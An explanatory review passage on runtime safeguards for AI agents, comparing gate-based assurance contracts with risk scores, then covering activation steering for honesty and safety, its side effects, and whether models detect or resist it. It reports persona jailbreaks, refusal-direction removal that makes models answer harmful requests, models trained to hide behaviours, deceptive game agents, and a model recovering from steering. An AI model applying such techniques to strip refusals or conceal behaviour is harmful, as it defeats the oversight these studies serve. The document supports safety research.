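Ng and colleagues' gate applies when the agent submits its work. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes a Runtime Assurance Contract, which makes the agent's authority depend on the state of the evidence before each consequential action. The contract specifies which actions are allowed, forbidden or subject to review, and which components may do which tasks. It also specifies who can review an action and how quickly, what the record must contain, what the agent does after a failure, and a set of mandatory gates.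 Each gate returns 1 (passed), 0 (failed) or unknown. The agent may act only under this condition:

Permit = [next step is "act"] ∧ [every applicable gate = 1]

In Zabolotnii's example, an agent prepares an order for medication. If the patient's medication list is out of date, the agent must refresh it. A qualified clinician must then approve the order within a set time, and if none is available, the agent waits or stops. Silence never counts as approval. An approval also lapses if the order, the rules or the patient's data change before the agent acts. A model's high confidence cannot replace a required check, and a missing record counts as a failure.

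The alternative is to add up risk scores and block an action when the total reaches a threshold. Zabolotnii cites a vendor's published example with a threshold of 0.6, in which a message that is 85% likely to be a request for credentials adds only 0.38 and gets through. He compared the two rules on 174 constructed cases of a coding agent proposing to write a file, half of them harmless. With the vendor's settings, the score let through 56 of the 63 writes that the policy required it to block, and the gates let through none. In the first run, the gates let through 7 of 24 other writes that needed human review. After Zabolotnii improved the detectors, the gates let none of these through, but he tested them on the same cases that had revealed the gaps.

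A gate loses its advantage over a score if the score's threshold is low enough. Zabolotnii considers signals that are either on or off, each of which appears alone in some case, and proves that the two rules always agree if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Any single signal is then enough to block the action, as with a gate.

A harder test used 124 cases written by another company's model, which had seen the policy but not the gates' code. The gates let through 35 of 79 faulty writes. Zabolotnii attributed two of these to the test setup and judged that the detectors were not meant to catch another 17, which left 16 of 62 faulty writes, or 26%. A well-tuned score let through exactly the same writes because it depended on the same detectors as the gates.

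Zabolotnii tested the contract on 18 short scenarios he wrote himself. The full contract gave the intended result in all 18, while a version without memory of earlier steps did so in 12. In a final test of 72 attempted actions in a simulated approval process for code, the contract and a conventional program with the same policy and memory both matched the labels of two model judges every time. He has not yet tested the contract on a deployed agent, where signals are noisy and reviewers have queues.

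## Changing a model's activations while it runs

A contract can hardly check whether the shop's agent tells a customer the truth about her refund, but an internal intervention might make the agent more honest. To intervene, the operator needs a direction in activation space that corresponds to honesty and a rule for moving activations along it.

### Finding a direction

Researchers usually find a direction by comparing activations from two sets of examples that differ in one respect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) does this for honesty with 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake at work, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the person affected asks about it. The model answers each question twice, with instructions that differ only at the end, where one version tells it to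 report truthfully and the other to deflect. Averaging the activations at one layer over the tokens of each answer gives 50 honest vectors and 50 dishonest ones.

The simplest way to get a direction from these is to subtract the average dishonest vector from the average honest one. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but suppose they had two, and the averages were (5, 4) for honest answers and (2, 0) for dishonest ones. The difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), a direction of length 1. Subtracting removes anything the two sets share, such as the topic, but leaves unintended differences, so if the honest answers were also longer, the direction would partly represent length.

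A trained classifier also gives a direction. Herbster and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that an activation h comes from an honest answer:

P(honest) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability. Dividing w by its length gives the direction, which pointed almost the same way as the difference of averages at every layer. The classifier also gives a boundary, the point along the direction where honesty and dishonesty are equally likely. A steering rule can use that boundary to decide whether to intervene.

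Researchers can also find steering directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. Each feature has its own direction, so someone who wants to steer toward honesty looks for a feature that is active in honest text. The features can include concepts that nobody thought to write examples for, but they may not include the one the researcher needs. The forum post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* cites work in which autoencoders learned different features from the same data when only their random starting points differed.

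*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods and found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. Prompting also outperformed steering in these tests. Herbster and colleagues attribute much of that gap to the examples used to compute the directions and to the choice of layer.

### Adding, removing and capping

The projection ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far an activation h already extends along a direction v of length 1, which is useful to know when moving h along v. It is the sum of the products of the matching entries of h and v. For h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The table applies five steering rules to this activation and to (4, 2), whose projection is 4.

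| Rule | New activation | Result for (2, 1) | Result for (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add v with strength α = 1 | h + αv | (2.6, 1.8) | (4.6, 2.8) |
| Remove v | h − ⟨h, v⟩v | (0.8, −0.6) | (1.6, −1.2) |
| Cap at a minimum of τ = 3 | h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0) | (2.6, 1.8) | (4, 2) |
| If the projection is below m = 3, move it to a target s = 5 | h + (s − ⟨h, v⟩)v | (3.8, 3.4) | (4, 2) |
| If the projection is below m = 3, mirror it across m | h + 2(m − ⟨h, v⟩)v | (3.2, 2.6) | (4, 2) |

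Lu, Gallagher and colleagues introduced activation capping in *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026). In the example, the projection of 2 is 1 below the minimum, so the formula adds one unit of v and h becomes (2.6, 1.8), whose projection is 3. The projection of (4, 2) is 4, which is already above the minimum, so min(4 − 3, 0) is zero and nothing changes. Replacing "min" with "max" in the formula turns the minimum into a maximum.

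Addition gives the same result as capping for (2, 1) only because the shortfall happens to equal the strength. It also raises the projection of (4, 2) to 5, although that projection was already above the minimum of 3. An activation with a projection of 0 would reach only 1 under addition, but 3 under capping. Addition always pushes by the same amount, which is one source of steering's side effects.

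Removal sets the projection to zero. If v represents refusal, for instance, removing it makes a model less likely to refuse.

The last two rules in the table come from Herbster and colleagues, who take m from the classifier's boundary. They set the target s from the typical projection of honest answers, so a token below the boundary ends up well within the range of honest answers. Capping is the special case in which the target equals the boundary. The mirror rule makes the push proportional to the shortfall, so a token just below the boundary hardly moves. A condition can also depend on something other than the projection onto v, such as whether the prompt resembles a known kind of harmful request.

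### Vectors for 512 concepts

Addition is still the most common rule, and *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* published in February 2026, applied it on a large scale. The study covers 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, personas, fields of expertise and attachments to particular places. To find the vector for a fear of marriage, the model receives several hundred prompts asking what it thinks of general statements such as "Money can't buy happiness". Some of the prompts first tell it to play someone who is afraid of marriage. A method called a recursive feature machine then extracts a direction from the activations at each layer:

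1. Fit a function f that predicts from an activation whether the prompt contained the extra instruction. It compares the activation with the training examples and gives the closest ones the most weight.
2. For each training activation xᵢ, compute the gradient ∇f(xᵢ), which measures how the prediction responds to a small change in each number.
3. Combine the gradients into a matrix, M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.
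4. Use M to redefine distance, so that differences that affect the prediction count for more, and return to step 1.

After a few rounds, the concept vector is the top eigenvector of M, the direction to which the predictions are most sensitive on average. Although the function f can be curved, unlike a logistic regression, the result is still a single direction. Beaglehole and colleagues add a multiple of this vector at nearly every layer, or subtract it to suppress the concept.

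UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) reports that finding and applying a vector took under a minute on one graphics processor and needed fewer than 500 examples. Newer and larger models were easier to steer, and steering improved performance on some narrow tasks, such as translating Python code into C++. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that the method can activate concepts in ways that prompting cannot, which is more optimistic than the results from Wu and colleagues suggest.

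The method can also make a model less safe. When the team suppressed the concept of refusal, a model answered requests it would normally decline. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights could do the same, so steering offers little protection against a hostile operator.

A follow-up study that shares an author with the *Science* paper found that steering success can depend heavily on which token researchers read the activations from. The candidates are the few formatting tokens at the end of every prompt, which mark the start of the model's reply. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tested the same 512 concepts on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. With the token used in the *Science* paper, 49.3% of concepts were steerable. For fears alone, the figure was 10.3% with that token and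 74.5% with another. For moods, it was 99.0% with the *Science* paper's token and 72.5% with the other.

Davarmanesh and colleagues instead pick a token separately for each layer, choosing the one that attends most to the extra instruction. Attention is how a token's vector takes in information from earlier tokens. Picking tokens this way raised the share of steerable concepts to 78.2%. They then also used attention to estimate how strongly each example expressed the concept and to select the layers to steer. With all three changes, the share reached about 95%. They report each comparison on the same 512 concepts, so the rate for new concepts may be lower. The results also mean that a failed attempt to steer is weak evidence that a model has no direction for the concept.

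How well a direction steers a model also depends on the text used to build it. In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), Ye, Ran and colleagues steered three models with directions built from different parts of the same kind of conversation. Directions from the last token of a prompt, just before the answer, succeeded 47.6% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for directions averaged over finished answers without the prompt, even though those answers visibly contained the behaviour. They conclude that the best activations to use come from just before the model produces the behaviour. However, Herbster and colleagues got a working honesty direction by averaging over answers, so this timing isn't strictly required.

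### The Assistant Axis

A language model can write in the voice of almost any character, but training gives it a default role as a helpful assistant. Lu and colleagues, a team that included Anthropic researchers, studied how firmly three open models stay in that role. The models were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Lu and colleagues began with 275 roles, including consultant, reviewer, bard and ghost. For each role, they combined five sets of instructions to play it with 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. This produced 1,200 answers per role. A second model judged how fully each answer expressed the role, and they discarded the answers that didn't express it. They then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role. To represent the Assistant,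 they used another 1,200 answers, produced with neutral instructions or none. The Assistant Axis is the average Assistant vector minus the average vector of the roles that the model fully adopted. They computed it separately at each layer.

They also looked for the direction along which the role vectors differ most, without using labels for which answers came from the Assistant. That direction was close to the axis in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lay toward one end, with the Assistant almost at the extreme, and ghosts, bards and other fantastical characters lay toward the other. The axis therefore seems to be a major feature of how these models represent characters, not just a product of the subtraction.

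Steering along the axis changed behaviour as expected. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally answered that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. After steering away from the Assistant end of the axis, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often made models write in a mystical or theatrical style.

#### Drift during conversations

Lu and colleagues then measured where models sit on the axis during ordinary use. Three frontier models shared the role of user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations about the user's emotional problems and in philosophical conversations about the nature of AI. This happened with all three tested models, whichever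 model played the user.

A model may end up far from the Assistant mainly because the user's messages have become more emotional or more insistent. This explanation fits the data better than the gradual slide that the word "drift" suggests. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous answer. Practical questions could bring the model back. In one conversation, Qwen was playing a broker of illegal financial information and gave unethical advice. After several requests for ordinary explanations, it returned to the Assistant's range and refused the next harmful request about half the time.

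Models also tended to give harmful answers more often when they were farther from the Assistant. Across 2,750 opening exchanges in which a model played some role, its position on the axis correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it answered a harmful question next. Harmful answers were very rare at the Assistant end. Far from that end, their frequency also depended on the character. For example, an angel and a demon were about equally distant from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

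#### What capping achieved

To keep models near the Assistant, Lu and colleagues capped activations so that their projections onto the axis could not fall below a minimum. The best threshold they tried was the 25th percentile of the projections they had recorded while mapping the roles. They report that this is close to the average for ordinary Assistant answers, so capping holds a model near its typical position and probably also changes many answers that were never at risk.

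Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped activations at every token in layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. Herbster and colleagues steered the same Llama model toward honesty at one layer and got their best results around layer 26. The best place to intervene evidently depends on the direction and the rule, so researchers have to search for it.

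The main test used 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, which tell a model to play someone who would help with a harmful request. Without any intervention, these succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same requests without a persona. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60%, while scores stayed about the same on four benchmarks covering following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. If the reduction were the same for each model, between 26% and 35% of the jailbreaks would still work.

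Lu and colleagues also replayed a few troubling conversations with capping on. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user who believed he was discovering a new kind of mind and whose family was worried. With capping, it hedged its claims about consciousness. In another, a distressed simulated user had become attached to Llama, which had endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it identified the distress and suggested contact with other people. These cases are encouraging, but a few chosen conversations can't establish how often capping would help.

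The 60% figure also has weaknesses. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold by comparing many settings on the same kind of jailbreaks and benchmarks they used to report the result, which tends to make the best setting look better than it is. They acknowledge that simulated users may not behave like real ones and that a single direction probably misses part of what makes up the Assistant. None of the models they tested was a frontier model or used step-by-step reasoning.

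The method also addresses only one kind of failure. Short, practical tasks keep a model at the Assistant end of the axis, and a planted email telling the shop's agent to send a refund to another account looks like such a task. Capping activations along this axis would probably do little to stop the agent from complying.

### Steering according to the risk

A more general defence would detect what is going wrong and steer only in the relevant direction. The conditional rules from Herbster and colleagues do part of this by not steering honest tokens. On MASK, a benchmark of whether models lie under pressure, the target rule raised Llama 3.3 70B's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%, and the mirror rule raised it to 75.5%. In a version of the game Among Us, where two impostors must deceive the other players, steering the impostors toward honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95%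 with the target rule and 80% with the mirror rule. Both tests used a single direction derived from the 50 workplace scenarios, which were unrelated to games.

Adding the same vector to every token lowered Llama's scores on all three capability benchmarks in that study, while the mirror rule preserved them best. The target rule did some damage when it steered Llama toward honesty, because many ordinary tokens fell below the boundary and the rule moved them all the way to the target. A conditional rule limits the damage only if harmless text falls on the side of the boundary that the rule leaves unchanged.

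A single request can involve several kinds of harm, such as a privacy violation and financial fraud. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents CAM-Steer, a method that uses a separate safety direction for each of seven categories of harm. For each category, it compares the current activation with typical safe and unsafe ones and computes a risk score from 0 to 1. It then combines the seven directions into one, weighting each by its score, or leaves the activation unchanged if every score is zero.

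CAM-Steer rotates the activation toward d instead of adding d to it:

h′ = ‖h‖(cos θ · z + sin θ · d)

Here ‖h‖ is the activation's length, z is the activation scaled to length 1, and d is at right angles to z. The angle θ grows with the risk. Rotation keeps this length the same, whereas addition in the earlier example increased the length of (2, 1) from about 2.24 to 3.16. When the team replaced rotation with a comparable form of addition, the defence success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell by about nine percentage points.

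The defence success rate is the share of harmful requests to which the model gives no unsafe response, as judged by another model. On Llama-3.1-8B, CAM-Steer raised it from 72.4% to 92.7%. Plain addition of one vector reached 87.1%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the categories. The two methods differed more on false positives, with plain addition scoring 85% and CAM-Steer 96% on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous. For prompts that combined several categories, CAM-Steer raised defence success on Qwen3-8B from 83.3% to 88.9%. It intervened on 0% of ordinary benchmark questions for Qwen, 3.8% for Llama and 16.2% for Gemma-2-9B, though its interventions on Gemma were generally weak.

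Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, apply a similar idea to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In all 15 models they examined, the reasoning was on average more harmful than the final answer. A model might work through the details of a dangerous request and then refuse it, leaving the details in a log. Their method has a direction for each of 20 safety principles, and adds a direction only if the prompt's activation is closer to the average unsafe example under that principle than to the average safe one.

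They tested it on three small open models with 2,000 new prompts. For a 7-billion-weight model from DeepSeek, unsafe reasoning traces fell from 354 to 197 and unsafe answers from 360 to 203. The reduction averaged 40.8% across this set and a second set of prompts from other sources, and the model kept 97.7% of its accuracy on general benchmarks. Another model, MiMo-7B, produced 77% fewer unsafe reasoning traces on the first set but only 24% fewer unsafe answers, so safer reasoning did not reliably lead to safer answers.

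The condition seems to be essential to this method. For the smallest model, conditional steering reduced the unsafe rate from 60% to 15%, while applying all 20 directions to every prompt reduced it only to 55%. Every rate in this comparison is a multiple of five percentage points, so the test may have used as few as 20 prompts, and the exact sizes of the reductions are uncertain. CAM-Steer and this method both depend on a fixed list of harms, so, like a contract, they may miss a danger that nobody listed.

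### Use in products

None of these studies documents steering in a deployed product. Lu and colleagues describe putting capping into production as an open challenge, and the experiments all used open models. Beaglehole and colleagues could not test their method on closed commercial models such as Claude. The shop could steer its agent only if it ran an open model itself.

The better-documented use is in evaluation. In AuditBench, developers train a hidden behaviour into a model and train the model not to admit it, and an investigating agent then tries to discover the behaviour. Herbster and colleagues report that an investigator using honesty steering found the behaviour in roughly 80–90% of cases, compared with about 40% for the steering tool in the original benchmark. Steering is easier to justify here than in a product because an evaluator can discard a garbled answer and try again with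 a different steering strength, while a customer would receive the garbled answer.

CAM-Steer caused no measurable delay in a typical exchange, and capping a layer takes very little arithmetic compared with running the model, so computation is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A company would have more trouble showing that a direction still works on its own frontier model, in long sessions with real users and tools. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* warns against safety plans that depend on steering, because Llama 3.3 70B, the model in several of these experiments, already shows some ability to recover from steering.

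## Side effects and failures of activation steering

Directions in activation space overlap, so steering along one usually changes other behaviour too. Suppose the shop makes its agent friendlier by adding α units of a direction v, and the agent's tendency to refuse requests depends on the projection of its activations onto another direction, r. The addition changes that projection by α⟨v, r⟩. If ⟨v, r⟩ is −0.3 and α is 5, the projection falls by 1.5, and the agent may now answer a request it would otherwise have narrowly refused. At the steered layer, the projection stays the same only if v is at right angles to r. But an activation with 4,096 numbers can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a model probably represents many more concepts than that. Even when v and r are at right angles, later layers can turn a change along v into a change along r.

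### Harmless goals that weaken refusals

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested whether steering for an innocent purpose makes a model easier to misuse. In their experiments, the developer controls the steering and attackers can only send messages. The researchers steered Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B with two vectors. To make the models more compliant, they paired each of 100 harmless instructions with the start of a refusal and the start of a helpful answer, then extracted the direction that separated refusals from answers. To make the models write valid JSON, a format that other programs can read, they compared activations for 400 questions with and without a request for JSON. Compliance steering cut Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON by 6 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model.

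Both vectors also led the models to answer more harmful requests. On HarmBench, a set of 400 such requests, compliance steering raised Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%. This is not very surprising, because the compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed. JSON steering raised Llama-2-7B's rate from 0% to 11.5%, which is more informative because none of the JSON examples concerned refusal. An automated jailbreak succeeded against Llama-2-7B 77% of the time without steering, 88.75% with JSON steering, and 95% with compliance steering.

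Another test counted how often the models refused harmful requests when nobody used a jailbreak:

| Model | No steering | JSON steering | Compliance steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 90% | 86% | 83% |
| Llama-3-8B | 86% | 83% | 30% |
| Gemma-7B | 90% | 85% | 68% |

These refusal rates depend heavily on the judge. With a different classifier, the unsteered Llama-3-8B's rate was 25% instead of 86%, but both kinds of steering still lowered it.

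Xiong and colleagues attribute the damage to steering's effect on the first few tokens of the answer, building on earlier work suggesting that safety training mainly affects how an answer begins. A model usually refuses after starting with an apology and answers after starting with "Sure" or an opening brace. To test their explanation, they took 125 harmful requests with harmful answers and measured how much steering changed the model's predictions at each token. The change was largest in the first few tokens and then levelled off. This fits their explanation, but starting steering only after the first few tokens and checking whether the refusals return would test it more directly.

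They also plotted the activations of harmful prompts in two dimensions. Compliance steering moved 60.8% of them across the line that separated harmful from harmless prompts, and JSON steering moved 58.2%. But the table shows that in Llama-3-8B, the model in the plots, compliance steering cut refusals by 56 points and JSON steering by only 3, so crossing the line can't be what decides whether the model refuses.

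As a remedy, they propose including safety examples when building the vector. They combined 50 harmless instructions, paired with helpful answers, with 50 harmful ones, paired with refusals. On Llama-3-8B, the rate of harmful answers was 36% with the original compliance vector, 5% with the new one and 4% without steering. Under the automated jailbreak, the rates were 93% with the original vector, 76% with the new one and 73% without steering. The remedy therefore almost restored the model's original level of safety, which was already poor against that jailbreak. They tested it on one model and describe the study as preliminary. They advise developers to test the steered model for safety before release, and again whenever they change the vector, the layers or the strength.

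### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li, Fastowski and colleagues published a broader audit, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, in March 2026. They built vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and hallucination, and applied them to six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. Depending on the vector, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The changes were largest when the harmful requests came with simple jailbreaks, and were typically under 15 points without a jailbreak.

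A trait's meaning poorly predicted how steering toward it affected safety. Steering toward sycophancy generally made models easier to attack, as one might expect, but steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights made them harder to attack. The vector's overlap with the model's refusal direction predicted the effect much better. Under one of the jailbreaks, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest. These estimates are rough because each model had only nine vectors.

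Steering with the vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights lowered attack success, but it also sharply increased the share of harmless requests that the Qwen models refused, because the vector points partly along the refusal direction. A vector for self-awareness points the other way, and it reduced these mistaken refusals but made the models easier to attack. A company that measured only attack success would miss the increase in refusals and conclude that the first vector had made its model safer.

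Li and colleagues tried to reduce the damage by subtracting the vector's component along the refusal direction before adding the vector to the activations. In the five larger models, this shrank the average change in attack success by only 15–25%. For Qwen 14B under one jailbreak, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. Overlap with the refusal direction had seemed to explain most of the effect, but removing it did not restore the original level of safety. They suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, or that later layers may recreate the component they removed.

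### Vectors that work backwards

Steering can also shift behaviour in the opposite direction to the one intended. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) built vectors intended to make models refuse more harmful requests. Steering instead lowered the refusal rate from 78% to 36–44% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 62% to 24–52% in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer. They built the vectors by the standard method of subtracting average activations, which produced vectors that pointed the wrong way at most layers for three of the four behaviours tested. Even a vector that works on average can fail on particular inputs, and Azizi and colleagues cite earlier work in which standard vectors shifted behaviour the wrong way on 30–50% of inputs.

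They explain these failures by curvature. Let L(v) be the average of −log p(y), where p(y) is the steered model's probability of a first token y that signals the intended behaviour, such as the "I" in "I can't help with that". The matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to v, called the Hessian, describes how sharply L curves as v changes in each direction. Along a few "sharp" directions, a tiny change in v has a large effect that varies erratically between inputs. Their remedy removes the vector's components along the 15 sharpest directions, e₁ to e₁₅:

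v′ = v − Σ ⟨v, eᵢ⟩eᵢ

These components make up only 1–5% of the vector's squared length, so v′ points almost the same way as v. With v′, Qwen refused 88–98% of harmful requests and Llama refused 74–76%, both more than without steering. Reversing the sign of v worked less well. At one layer of Qwen, the model refused 68% of harmful requests with the reversed vector, compared with 98% with v′.

This remedy restored the original refusal rate in these two models, but the refusal scores came largely from keyword matching, which put the unsteered Mistral-7B at 12% when a model judge put it at 52%. The remedy also helps attackers. When Azizi and colleagues subtracted v′ to break Qwen's safety training, the model failed to refuse 80% of harmful requests, compared with 68% when they subtracted the original vector.

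The evidence for the explanation is also weaker than the evidence for the improvement. Steering with the sharp components alone shifted behaviour the wrong way on 53–100% of inputs in all 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer. But random vectors did the same on 60–86% of inputs in most combinations, which means many of these rates are no worse than chance. The evidence is strongest for refusal in Llama, where the sharp components shifted behaviour the wrong way on every input.

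Steering's influence also grows as an answer gets longer, because each steered token becomes part of the input for later tokens. In Mistral, the gap between steered and unsteered predictions grew 3.8-fold over 100 tokens with the standard vector and 2.5-fold with v′. Steering is meant to change predictions, so a growing gap doesn't prove that the text became incoherent. But the study scored answers of at most 150 tokens, and an agent's session can run to many thousands.

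### Finding a strength that works

An operator must also choose how strongly to steer. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many strengths. They counted an answer as a success if it addressed the prompt coherently and expressed the concept. When the concept was emojis, for example, a model steered too weakly wrote an ordinary answer, and one steered too strongly wrote a string of emojis. Success rates averaged between 11% and 23%, depending on the model and the type of vector. These averages include strengths that were clearly too low or too high, so a careful operator would do better. The range of useful strengths varied greatly between concepts, and for some, a small increase in strength was enough to go from no visible effect to incoherent answers.

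Surface features such as emojis and capital letters were harder to steer than habits such as giving a warning or asking a clarifying question. For Gemma-2-2B with one type of vector, the success rates were 12% for surface features and 30% for habits. Valid JSON might therefore be one of the harder targets for steering.

Fan and colleagues reduce the computation needed to find a steering strength by predicting the result of steering from the first few tokens. They run the same tokens through the model with and without steering, and a classifier compares the activations. On concepts it had not seen in training, the classifier scored around 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A search guided by the classifier found about 98% as many successes as trying every strength, while generating about 11% as many tokens. The first two tokens supplied over three-quarters of the useful information, which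 fits the account from Xiong and colleagues. But the method selects strengths for coherence and the chosen concept, so a strength it recommends could still weaken refusals.

A product would probably use one steering strength for all its users. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) test steering under this condition in *FaithSteer-BENCH*. They choose a strength on separate data, keep it fixed, and apply three pass-or-fail gates. The control gate tests whether steering reliably produces the intended behaviour, the utility gate tests whether the model keeps its general abilities, and the robustness gate tests whether the effect survives changes to the prompt. For refusal, they report results for two steering methods on four models. None of the eight combinations passed the control gate, four passed the utility gate, and one passed the robustness gate.

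Steering can change a model's answers and still fail the control gate. On multiple-choice questions about refusal, one method raised Gemma-7B's rate of intended answers from 32% to 74%. The gate also requires a high absolute score and stable results, so whether a method passes depends partly on where Ding and colleagues set the thresholds. Results varied widely between methods. On the hallucination questions, Llama-2-7B chose the intended answer 58% of the time without steering, 84% with one method and 28% with another.

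The largest losses in the robustness tests came when the questions were encoded in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. The average probability of the intended answer fell to about 0.5 in every model with every method, most likely because these small models couldn't read the encoded questions, in which case the drop is weak evidence about steering. Giving the model a role to play or rewording the prompt's template is a fairer test, and the effects were mixed. A role prompt lowered the probability of the intended answer on hallucination questions from 0.83 to 0.68 in Llama-2-7B, but raised it on refusal questions from 0.75 to 0.88 in Llama-2-13B. *FaithSteer-BENCH* diagnoses these failures but offers no remedy.

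### Whether a model can detect steering

Safety evaluations that use steering usually assume that the model can't detect it. Lindsey tested this assumption on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Lindsey told the models in the prompt that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injection before it had written any text from which it could have inferred the injected concept.

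*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of trials, depending on the layer, and Llama 3.1 405B in up to 31.7%. These rates exclude incoherent answers, which were common under strong steering. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but Qwen had only 30 such trials, so its actual false-positive rate could still be nearly 10%.

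The models were much worse at naming the injected concept. Qwen was correct at most 13.9% of the time, and Llama at most 12.9%. About three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but lack reliable access to what it is. Some of the detections may not be genuine either. At one of the settings where detection seemed most reliable, the steered Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many other layers, it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

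A model that answers "no" may still carry signs of the injection. In trials where the two models denied detecting anything, the odds of "yes" at middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, and later layers suppressed this signal. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a similar process in Gemma3-27B. Features in the layers just after the injection respond to the disturbance and turn off later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". The ability to detect injections first appears when developers train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Removing the refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. Detection may have improved because refusal training also teaches models to deny having thoughts.

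In all these tests, the model is told that an injection is possible. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports fewer detections and more false positives when the prompt only asks whether the model notices anything unusual. A model steered in ordinary use, without being asked, may be even less likely to mention the steering.

Models can be trained to detect steering, however. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report injections and name the injected concept. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections of new concepts and named 71.2% of them correctly, with no false positives. The weakest detected 43.3%. The learned ability was fairly narrow. In Gemma 2 9B, detection rates were high for vectors similar in direction to those from the training method, but at most 9% for vectors from methods that produced quite different directions.

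Training models to detect steering did not help them resist it. Rivera and Africa steered five models toward wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the wrong answer more often after detection training. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This was partly because strong steering had made the original models incoherent, while the trained models remained fluent and gave the wrong answer clearly. Even without steering, the training raised Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23%. Gemma's score on a mathematics test fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, and a weaker version of the training that preserved detection recovered only part of that loss.

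A model's ability to detect steering matters most for evaluations. Suppose an investigator steers a model toward honesty and it admits to a hidden behaviour. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) raises the possibility that a steered model complies because it noticed the intervention, so the investigator can't assume that the model would behave the same way if the same change had arisen naturally. Detection also doesn't protect against a hostile operator, because the model can report the steering and still do what the operator wants.

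### Recovering in the middle of an answer

Llama 3.3 70B sometimes overcomes steering without special training. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked it practical questions while steering it toward unrelated topics. In one case, they asked how to calculate probabilities while steering it toward body positions. The model began by discussing standing and sitting, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then gave a mostly correct explanation. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered trials, compared with less than 1% for four smaller models. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials. These figures include only explicit restarts, so they miss any silent recovery.

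The model doesn't have to detect the steering to restart its answer, because reading its own off-topic text is enough. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the off-topic beginning of an answer, it restarted more often than the steered model did, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with 50% under steering. It is harder to explain how the steered model stays on topic afterwards. When they kept steering it, the text it wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 for text that followed an on-topic passage of the same length. The correction seems to help the model resist the steering, though its wording may simply provide better context.

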